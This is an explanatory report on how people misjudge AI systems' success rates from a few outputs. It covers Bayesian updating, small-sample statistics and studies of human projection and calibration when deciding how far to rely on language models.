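# How people misjudge AI capability from small samples of interaction

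## What a handful of outputs can and cannot show

People usually decide what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do after seeing a few of its outputs. An office worker asks a chatbot for three summaries, or a manager watches a demonstration, then decides whether to use the system, buy it or stop checking its work. People who know about formal testing do this too. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who use AI every day, and found that 82% had judged a model by trying it on their own prompts or tasks. Of those asked, 86% had met a model that felt different from what its benchmark scores (its marks on standard tests) suggested. The volunteers were recruited through social media posts aimed at a technical audience, so the figures probably overstate how much the general public experiments.

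The outputs a person has seen are a sample of all the outputs the system would produce in use. She needs to know the success rate, which is the share of tasks of a stated kind that the system completes correctly. Probability theory determines how much she can learn about that rate from a sample of a given size, and without it no one can tell whether a person who changes her mind after three outputs has overreacted.

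### Three successes out of three

Take a person who tries a system on three tasks, sees three correct results, and has to decide whether to hand it a hundred more tasks of the same kind. Suppose she starts with no idea how good the system is, so that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. This is her prior belief, and statisticians write it as Beta(1,1). The Beta distribution is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters that work like counts of successes and failures. To update, she adds what she saw to the counts. After s successes and f failures her posterior belief is Beta(1+s, 1+f), and the success rate she should expect is

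(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

Three successes and no failures give 4/5, or 80%. With two successes and one failure the answer would be 3/5, or 60%.

So she should expect about 20 failures in the next hundred tasks. That average hides a very wide spread. On the same assumptions, the chance that all hundred succeed is 4/104, just under 4%. The chance that at least 90 succeed is a little over a third, and there is a 6% chance that fewer than half do. (Statisticians call this spread of possible counts the Beta-binomial distribution.)

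A second calculation uses no prior and finds the success rates compatible with what she saw. A system that succeeds only 29% of the time would still get three out of three about one time in forty, since 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 is roughly 0.025. The exact 95% interval excludes only rates that would make the result rarer than that, so it runs from about 29% to 100% and rules out little besides very poor systems.

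Chance also leads people to disagree about a system, even when they report their experience accurately. If a thousand people each try three tasks on a system that succeeds half the time, about 125 of them will see it succeed on all three, and about 125 will see it fail on all three.

The prior matters a great deal at this size. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, a study of how people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy, use a more general form of the same rule:

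(S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures).

Here p₀ is the success rate the person expected at the start, and S is the number of observations that expectation is worth. The uniform prior has p₀ = 50% and S = 2. Where a participant's answers gave no usable value for S, Biswas and colleagues mostly used 10. Someone who starts at 50% with S = 10 should move only to 8/13, about 62%, after three successes. A person may therefore be reasoning well whether their estimate barely moves or rises by thirty points. To tell whether they made a mistake, one needs to know what they believed beforehand and how firmly.

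### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A sample often contains no examples of the rare failure people are worried about. Medicine has a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons and gave the derivation. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for n above 30.

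| Successes in a row | Expected success rate (uniform prior) | Low end of exact 95% interval | Exact 95% upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 29% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 92% | 69% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 97% | 88% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 1.0% | 1% |

The third and fourth columns differ slightly because the interval splits its 5% error between both ends, while the upper bound puts it all at one end. For three trials, the rule of three is useless because it allows any failure rate.

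Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, so Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single study. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives a similar example, in which a hospital moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitors and none of the first 100 patients comes to harm over six months. By the rule, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

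Professional AI testers have this problem too. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual error bar for a proportion, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), has zero width when a model gets every question right, so three out of three would come out as 100%, plus or minus zero. They simulated thousands of tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates. The usual intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the Beta update did much better. For three out of three, the Beta interval runs from about 40% to 99%, somewhat narrower than the exact interval because the uniform prior adds information.

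All of these formulas assume that the trials are independent, and a casual user's trials often aren't. Bowyer and colleagues discuss tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. A model that finds the passage easy will tend to get all of them right, and the same applies to three questions about one contract. In the extreme case, where the three answers are always either all right or all wrong, she has effectively run one trial, and the exact interval for one success in one trial has a lower limit of 2.5%.

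### Five ways a sample misleads

A sample of outputs can mislead because it is too small, comes from the wrong tasks, or is out of date. The person can also misread the outputs or generalise from them using the wrong rule. Running more trials of the same kind fixes only the sample size.

Smallness is the fault in the table above, and it shrinks predictably. The low end of the interval climbs from 29% to 88% between three successes and thirty. (Telling two good systems apart takes far more tasks than that.)

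Testing the wrong tasks is a problem because the boundary of what a system can do, its uneven frontier, does not follow human ideas of easy and hard. Many sources call it the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a study of management consultants. Suppose 70 of the hundred waiting tasks resemble the three she tried, and the system succeeds on 95% of those. The other 30 look no harder to her, but the system succeeds on only 20% of them. She will get about 72 or 73 successes. If she runs three hundred more trials like her first three, she will estimate the 95% success rate precisely but still know nothing about the other 30 tasks.

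Trying tasks from one's own work is a sensible answer to this problem, and it was among the most common methods in the survey by Itzhak and colleagues. They also showed how much the choice of task can matter. They had a language model rewrite standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user, then had AI judges pick the better of two models' answers from that user's point of view. For a simulated beginner, the win rate between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B went from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones. With a neutral rewording, it was 6%. Because both the judges and the users were simulated, this is stronger evidence that a verdict can flip with the prompts than of what real beginners prefer. Testing on one's own work also doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because the task that comes to mind for a trial may well be shorter and tidier than one's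 usual work.

Misreading is harder to notice. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* warns that some AI answers look credible even when they are wrong. If a system is right 60% of the time and its user accepts half of its wrong answers as right, it will seem to her to be right 80% of the time, and more trials will only make her surer of that figure. In the survey, 92% of respondents said they judged outputs by correctness and 59% by clarity. Correctness often takes more work to judge than clarity, which is visible on the page, and a person trying a system to save work has some reason to skip that check.

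Samples also become outdated when the system changes. The Beta update assumes a fixed success rate, whereas MIT Sloan's definition of the frontier includes how it "is changing over time". If a user sees 4 successes in 10 trials of an old version and 9 in 10 of its replacement, her pooled record is 13 out of 20, or 65%, which describes neither version. Extra trials help only if she runs them on the current version and discards the old results, and people who gave up after the old version's failures never run these new trials.

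The remaining fault is in the inference itself. Its best-known form is the "law of small numbers", the mistaken belief that a small sample will closely resemble the whole it comes from. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine an experiment on 20 subjects with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists then estimated the chance that a further 10 subjects, taken separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. Their median answer was 85%. If the real effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the chance is slightly under half, because the expected z for 10 subjects is about 1.58 and the test requires 1.645. Despite their professional experience of samples, these respondents expected a small one to repeat the pattern of the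 larger.

Later research suggests that people can make too little of a few outputs as well as too much. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for accurate judgments about coin flips. The participants exaggerated how often short sequences would balance between heads and tails, in line with the law of small numbers, but they also put too little trust in large samples. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) argue that people know which way to revise their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

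Suppose a system's success rate is either 90% or 60%. One success favours the higher rate by only 1.5 to 1, while one failure favours the lower rate by 4 to 1, which outweighs three successes together (about 3.4 to 1). Work on other subjects suggests that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, users will make too much of each success and too little of each failure. Direct tests with AI show more varied errors. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people both underreacted to feedback and carried beliefs over between unrelated tasks.

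### Calibration and reliance

People are calibrated when success occurs as often as they expect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update on AI recommendations, the AI was right 80% of the time when it recommended the answer "under 21", but participants in the two experimental groups put its accuracy at 62% and 58% on average. A group's average estimate can also be accurate when few of its members' estimates are. When the AI recommended "over 21", it was right 73% of the time, and one group's average estimate was 71%. That average was close because guesses that were too high cancelled guesses that were too low, and the group's individual members were off by 14 points on average.

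People's beliefs about an AI system's capability matter because they affect how people use it. Over-reliance means using a system's output where it is worse than the alternative, and under-reliance means not using it where it is better. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connected both to calibration, writing that trust above a system's capabilities leads to misuse and trust below them leads to disuse.

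Lee and See's example of too much reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The correct positions the crew had seen before were no evidence about equipment that had since broken down. As an example of too little reliance, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If the condition occurs once in a thousand checks, an alarm that never misses it but sounds wrongly in 1% of the other checks will give about ten false alarms for every true one, so the operator learns from a sample made up mostly of false alarms.

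Even a well-calibrated user has to compare a system's accuracy with her own before deciding whether to use it. If she correctly estimates that the system gets 80% of tasks right, she over-relies on it when she uses it for tasks she would get 95% right herself, and under-relies on it when she refuses it for tasks she would get 60% right. She may also have to make this comparison separately for each kind of task. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions of a system. Three successes on one kind of task give her almost no basis for trust that is specific in this way.

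## Predicting the next answer from one answer: a survey of 19,000 judgements

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use one answer from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict whether it will get a different question right. They call the rule people follow the human generalization function. Its input is the answer a person saw, and its output is the person's belief that the model will get the other question right.

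Vafa and colleagues assume that people use a model where they expect it to succeed. This seems reasonable, because in the simulations in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants' beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they delegated a task to it and accepted its output.

### The survey

Each participant read a question, x, and stated how likely an LLM was to answer it correctly. She then saw how an LLM had responded to another question, x′, and could revise her estimate for x. Her belief change is

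b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f),

where f is the model, b(x | f) is her prior belief and b(x | x′, f) is her posterior belief. The researchers did not name any model, so participants were judging LLMs in general.

The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, which covers subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. The other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose tasks because LLMs did poorly on them. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in studies, and had to pass two comprehension checks. Each judged 15 pairs of questions for $2.50, typically in about 12 minutes.

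Most randomly chosen pairs changed no belief. To find pairs that did, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, then drew most of the next stage from the top tenth of its predictions. This produced 18,480 judgements. They added 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people, and counted the majority response to each as one judgement, for a total of 18,972. Because the sampling favoured pairs likely to change beliefs, the share of changed beliefs in these data is higher than it would be for random pairs.

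The many unchanged beliefs don't fit well with the claim that people overreact to a few outputs. By the updating rule in the previous section, someone who starts at 50% and treats that expectation as worth ten observations should move to 6/11, about 55%, after one success on the same kind of task. For an unrelated task she should move less, though probably not by exactly zero, because a right answer is slight evidence that the model is good in general. If people who don't move at all are making a mistake, it is a small one, and it is underreaction. (When people work through whole tasks, impressions do carry over between unrelated ones, as a later section describes.)

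### Which answers change beliefs

Vafa and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict belief changes. Its inputs were the text of both questions and whether the LLM had answered x′ correctly. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

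BERT reached 0.81. A baseline using only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. More than half of BERT's advantage over the simplest baseline came from something more specific than whether the questions shared a task. People's generalisations have enough in common for a program to learn them from the wording of the questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reached 0.64. It was given ten examples in its prompt, whereas BERT was trained on the whole dataset, so the gap is weak evidence about which model is better suited to the job.

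Vafa and colleagues then ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs, once as if the LLM had answered x′ correctly and once as if it had not. The average predicted chance of a belief change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one of their examples, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's view of how the model would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might. One participant wrote that they had revised their belief because the LLM "had a problem with an easy question". That looks like human projection, the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for AI.

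People's stronger response to wrong answers isn't necessarily a mistake because, as the previous section showed, one failure can be much stronger evidence than one success. The figures of 0.46 and 0.32 are also the chances of a belief changing, not the size of the change, so someone could revise after every failure and still revise too little.

### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the weight of question x in the test, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

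Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

In use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues write h(x|f) for the share of a person's use of model f that goes to question x, and define performance under human deployment as

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

The weights now depend on the model, because people give different work to a model that has impressed them. One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other answers correctly. The dominant model can never score lower on a benchmark, where both models get the same questions, but it can score lower when people choose what to ask each one.

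Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic and calculus. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. Model B can do everything A can and also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but it fails on single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic. She wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics, as she would about a person who had mastered multivariable calculus.

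There are 100 questions of each type. She gives A the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets all of them right. She gives B all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, a success rate of 67%.

Which model served her better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and on how she would otherwise have answered the questions. B gave her 100 more right answers than A but also 100 wrong ones, so she is worse off with B only if a wrong answer does her more harm than a right answer does good. If she can do calculus herself with 90% accuracy, then using A for arithmetic and doing the rest by hand gives 280 right answers out of 300, compared with 200 if B does everything. B would have been the better model if she had known where it fails, because she could have done only the single-variable questions herself and got 290 right.

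Vafa and colleagues also prove that a weaker model can outscore one that dominates it whenever the dominant model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. If people use the dominant model only on a question it gets wrong, and the weaker one only on a question it gets right, the dominant model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody would choose questions this way, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. Whether it happens with real models and real beliefs is an empirical question.

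### GPT-4 falls from first to last

To look for a reversal, Vafa and colleagues compared beliefs with the actual answers of eight LLMs. Their measure is called weighted accuracy. For one question it is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The number α sets how much more the wrong answers count. The researchers divide the total by the most credit anyone could have earned for that model, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

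Each α corresponds to a threshold for using the model. A person who believes the answer is right with probability b expects credit of b if she uses it and α(1 − b) if she doesn't, so using it is better when b exceeds α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, which might suit someone brainstorming product names. With α = 99 it is 99%, which is closer to what someone would want for medical advice.

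These are the scores for four of the eight models (higher is better):

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 is the best of the eight models and Alpaca, a small model, is the worst. At 99%, their positions are reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

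### How much the reversal proves

The best and worst models are only 0.013 apart at the 99% threshold, compared with 0.103 at 50%. The comparison rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the published table has no standard errors. GPT-4 still leads at 90%. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different scoring rule, cross-entropy, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and came last only at 99%.

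The measure in the 99% column gives credit in proportion to people's beliefs, rather than applying a 99% threshold to them. With α = 99, wrong answers count for so much that the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that, on the questions it got wrong, people would on average give it about a 62% chance of being right. For Alpaca the figure is about 61%. A user who required 99% confidence would not use either model at those levels of belief.

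Dividing by the most credit available also cancels the advantage of making fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 gets 30 questions in a hundred wrong and Alpaca gets 65 wrong (invented numbers). If people rely on each model in proportion to their beliefs, they accept about 19 wrong answers from GPT-4 and about 40 from Alpaca. So GPT-4 could have the worst score in the 99% column and still do its users much less harm than Alpaca.

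The beliefs in this test were simulated, too. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers filled in the size of the change from survey averages. For a given pair of questions, the simulated belief depends only on whether the model got x′ right. A more accurate model gets x′ right more often, which raises the simulated confidence on all questions, including those the model will get wrong. Any better model is therefore likely to show some drop in the 99% column unless its mistakes fall where people expect them. Real users would know which model they were using, and might start with more confidence in GPT-4 than in Alpaca.

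A one-point difference in belief matters mainly to people close to their threshold, but larger errors have clearer effects. In the theoretical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the AI's true success rate is 65%. Workers who believe it is 60% do some work by hand that they would otherwise have delegated. The paper also warns of the risk when workers believe it is 70%.

The survey has two other limits. Participants saw only one answer, whereas most users see several before they decide, and the eight LLMs date from 2023. Vafa and colleagues suggest that one could use Bayes' rule to compute the effect of several answers from their data, but they did not test whether people combine answers that way.

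### People are easier to predict

People who generalise badly about LLMs may simply be bad at generalising. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small side study, using high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. They told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which. Fifteen other people supplied 300 human answers, and the analysis covered 585 pairs of questions.

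Participants' beliefs were better calibrated for people than for LLMs. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, a person's answer was right more often than an LLM's, and when they were confident that it would be wrong, a person's answer was wrong more often. Participants didn't know whose answers they were judging, so their attitudes to AI can't explain the difference. It must come from the pattern of right and wrong answers, though with fifteen people and two kinds of question it could be specific to this test.

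In *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), MIT's news article about the study, Rambachan says that generalisation breaks down because LLMs don't show patterns of expertise as people do. He adds that people may improve as they gain experience with LLMs. Alex Imas, an economist not involved in the study, warns in the same article that unexpected mistakes may discourage people from using the models at all. The arithmetic and calculus example doesn't cover this risk of under-reliance.

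Two of the three researchers later co-wrote *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which explains why one answer can be good evidence about a person and poor evidence about a model. The paper argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. A correct definition rules out that misunderstanding, so an examiner doesn't need to ask for twenty poems. This inference fails for a model that can define a haiku correctly and still write bad ones.

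Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. When judging whether something was an example, the models scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 is coin-flipping, which corresponds to about 28% wrong answers. Requiring several correct judgements as well as the definition improved the later results only modestly, so seeing a few more successes would not have helped a user much. The researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks, but judged from examples that such people would not make these mistakes.

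### Newer models

Current models fail much less often, but it is still hard to predict one failure from another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each group had four prompts that differed only in details like names or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. But with four attempts at each prompt, they got every attempt right in only 80% to 92% of groups.

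A model that failed one prompt in a group usually passed the others. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between failures within a group was only 0.09 to 0.20, and in most groups with any failure, the model failed exactly one of the four prompts. If a failure meant that the model lacked an ability, it would tend to fail the other prompts in the group as well.

Even a weak correlation can justify a sizeable change in expectations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed about 6% of prompts, where failing means giving fewer than four right answers out of four. With a correlation of 0.15, one failure raises the chance of failure on a near-identical prompt from 6% to about 20%, while a success lowers it only to about 5%. People are therefore right to react more to a failure than to a success, but even after a failure the model has about an 80% chance of succeeding on the next prompt. These rates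 don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong.

A predictable model may be more useful than a more accurate one, and *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this. It scores each model together with a program that predicts the model's mistakes. It measures the share of questions a user could hand over while keeping errors below, say, 5%. In the paper's illustration, a model that is right 50% of the time beats one that is right 66% of the time, because the program is much better at predicting the weaker model's mistakes. This score is closer to performance under human deployment than weighted accuracy is, because it counts mistakes only on the questions the model is given. But a program makes the predictions, so the score doesn't show which questions people would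 hand over.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies similar reasoning to human review in companies. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate when working alone, but to meet the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Better warning signs didn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate in development tests, and Qwen's warning signs were better at predicting its failures, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's.

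These studies support the argument that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a model is. But none of them repeats the survey on current models, so they don't show whether people's confidence in the best models is now better or worse calibrated than it was for GPT-4.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A small experiment gives some support to Rambachan's hope that people will improve. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures. The experiment had no comparison group,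 so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

The averages hide large changes in both directions. On questions about global facts, participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87%. It fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Even when a description of a model's failures is accurate, users still have to judge which of their questions it applies to.

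## Judging AI by what people find hard: maths problems and a parenting chatbot

People often assume that someone who can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones, which works well for judging other people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same rule to AI, which leads to the human projection mentioned in the previous section. They modelled this mathematically and tested it with school maths problems and a chatbot that answers parents' questions.

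### One ability, one scale of difficulty

In the model, a user wants to predict how often a solver, human or AI, will succeed at tasks in one field, such as maths. She assumes the solver has a single level of ability, θ, and each task has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardised tests use models like this to score students.

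A further assumption determines which results tell her most. A success says more about the solver if the task was hard, because weak solvers rarely manage hard tasks. A failure says more if the task was easy, because strong solvers rarely fail easy ones. (The inequality for failures is printed the wrong way round in the paper, but its predictions match the standard test models, which satisfy the condition as given here.)

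Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong solver gets 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 60% and 10%. The user starts out thinking that the solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. One result changes her view as follows:

| What she sees | Strength of the evidence | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
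| Nothing yet | none | 50% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 4 to 1 for weak | 20% | 16% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 1.5 to 1 for weak | 40% | 22% |
| Success on an easy problem | 1.5 to 1 for strong | 60% | 28% |
| Success on a hard problem | 4 to 1 for strong | 80% | 34% |

This is sound reasoning about people. It can go wrong for AI, because the user also has to decide which problems are easy for an AI. In the model, the difficulty she assigns to a task is

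λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for people, δ_A is its true difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, she treats a sum that most ten-year-olds can do as easy for the AI too, and counts a failure on it 4 to 1 against the AI. But if the AI fails easy and hard sums equally often, every failure should count the same.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

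Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They gave the problems to adults recruited online and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67% of the problems correctly, with about 95% right on the easiest tenth and 21% on the hardest. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, and its results had no statistically reliable relation to how hard the adults found the problems.

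In the main experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and 222 others estimated the chance for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first, and more accurate estimates earned more money. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, estimates fell by 0.66 points for people and 0.32 points for ChatGPT.

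On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems, which was nearly right. But they were wrong about which problems it would fail. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but when a participant was 10 points more confident about one problem than another, ChatGPT's success rate on that problem was only 0.6 points higher. When participants judged people, the same difference in confidence corresponded to a success rate 5.8 points higher.

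The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because participants thought it was better at maths than people are, not because they projected human difficulty onto it only halfway. Anyone who expects a high success rate overall has less room to lower it for hard problems. Among participants who judged people, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

The size of the mistake depends on which AI people were judging. As problems got harder for people, ChatGPT's estimated success rate fell by about 0.1 points per point of difficulty, but the margin of error was wide enough that it may not have fallen at all. GPT-4 solved nearly all the problems, which left little room for any pattern. On the same test, the success rate of Google's Bard fell by about 0.3 points per point of difficulty. The average participant's beliefs would therefore have been about right for how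 Bard's success varied with difficulty, but too optimistic about its success overall. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. They point out that a user with little information may learn faster from a rough rule than by tracking each kind of task separately.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, but mismatches between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI continued in later models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the example of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people solved in 62% of recorded attempts, typically in about two minutes. The leading AI systems scored under 5% when the puzzles came out in 2025.

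### Hard successes counted for more than easy failures

To see how people revise their beliefs, Dreyfuss and Raux asked each participant for an estimate about one of the ten hardest problems. They then showed the participant a result on another problem, either very easy or very hard, and asked for a new estimate.

The changes went in the predicted directions. The researchers estimated that a success on a hard problem raised beliefs about ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For participants judging people, the differences were about 16 and 11 points. So the best-known version of the idea, that one absurd mistake ruins people's confidence in an AI, had the weakest support.

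One possible reason is that people also generalise directly between similar tasks. They were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one. That would partly offset the extra drop in their expectations after a failure on an easy problem.

People project human preferences onto AI even when a question has no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or give to a stranger, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had.

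Experience with AI didn't make these predictions more accurate. In a follow-up, 300 new participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the first group had onto AI. But their predictions were much more accurate, because other people's choices are more like their own.

### Why a manager who projects won't split the work

Projection matters in practice if it changes who does which task. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a manager with two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. She can give each kind to her staff or to an AI. She knows how good her staff are, sees many results and projects human difficulty fully. The researchers ask which arrangements she would keep once she has seen their results. (The technical name for such an arrangement is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It is the best choice given her beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results it produces as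 closely as her model of the world allows.)

They prove that she would never keep dividing the tasks between the AI and her staff. Suppose she uses the AI only for the hard tasks, and it does better than her staff. Because she ranks ability on a single scale, she concludes that the AI is at least as good as her staff at everything, and gives it the easy tasks too. If it does worse than her staff on the hard tasks, she decides that it has less ability and stops using it. Seeing more results from the hard tasks doesn't help, because they make her surer of the AI's ability but contain no information about how it does on the easy ones.

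Using no AI is always stable, because she then sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it. Using AI for everything is stable if its combined results on the two kinds of task suggest that it is more able than her staff. In the simplest logistic model, a standard model for scoring tests, this is true when the AI's two success rates add up to more than her staff's.

Dreyfuss and Raux built an experiment around this situation. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With ten problems of each kind, the possible choices give these expected results:

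| Work given to the AI | Successes on easy problems | Successes on hard problems | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |

The AI's total success is higher than people's, so a manager who projects could decide to use it for everything. She would get 13.2 successes, while the best split would give her 14.4. In this example, over-relying on the AI therefore loses her 1.2 successes, far fewer than the 4.3 lost by rejecting it altogether.

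The same reasoning can delay adoption. An earlier AI might solve 40% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. Its rates add up to 90, below the staff's 101, so the manager won't keep it if she tries it on everything. Yet giving it only the hard problems would raise her total from 10.1 to 12.8. Dreyfuss and Raux show more generally that, as AI improves, a manager who projects adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

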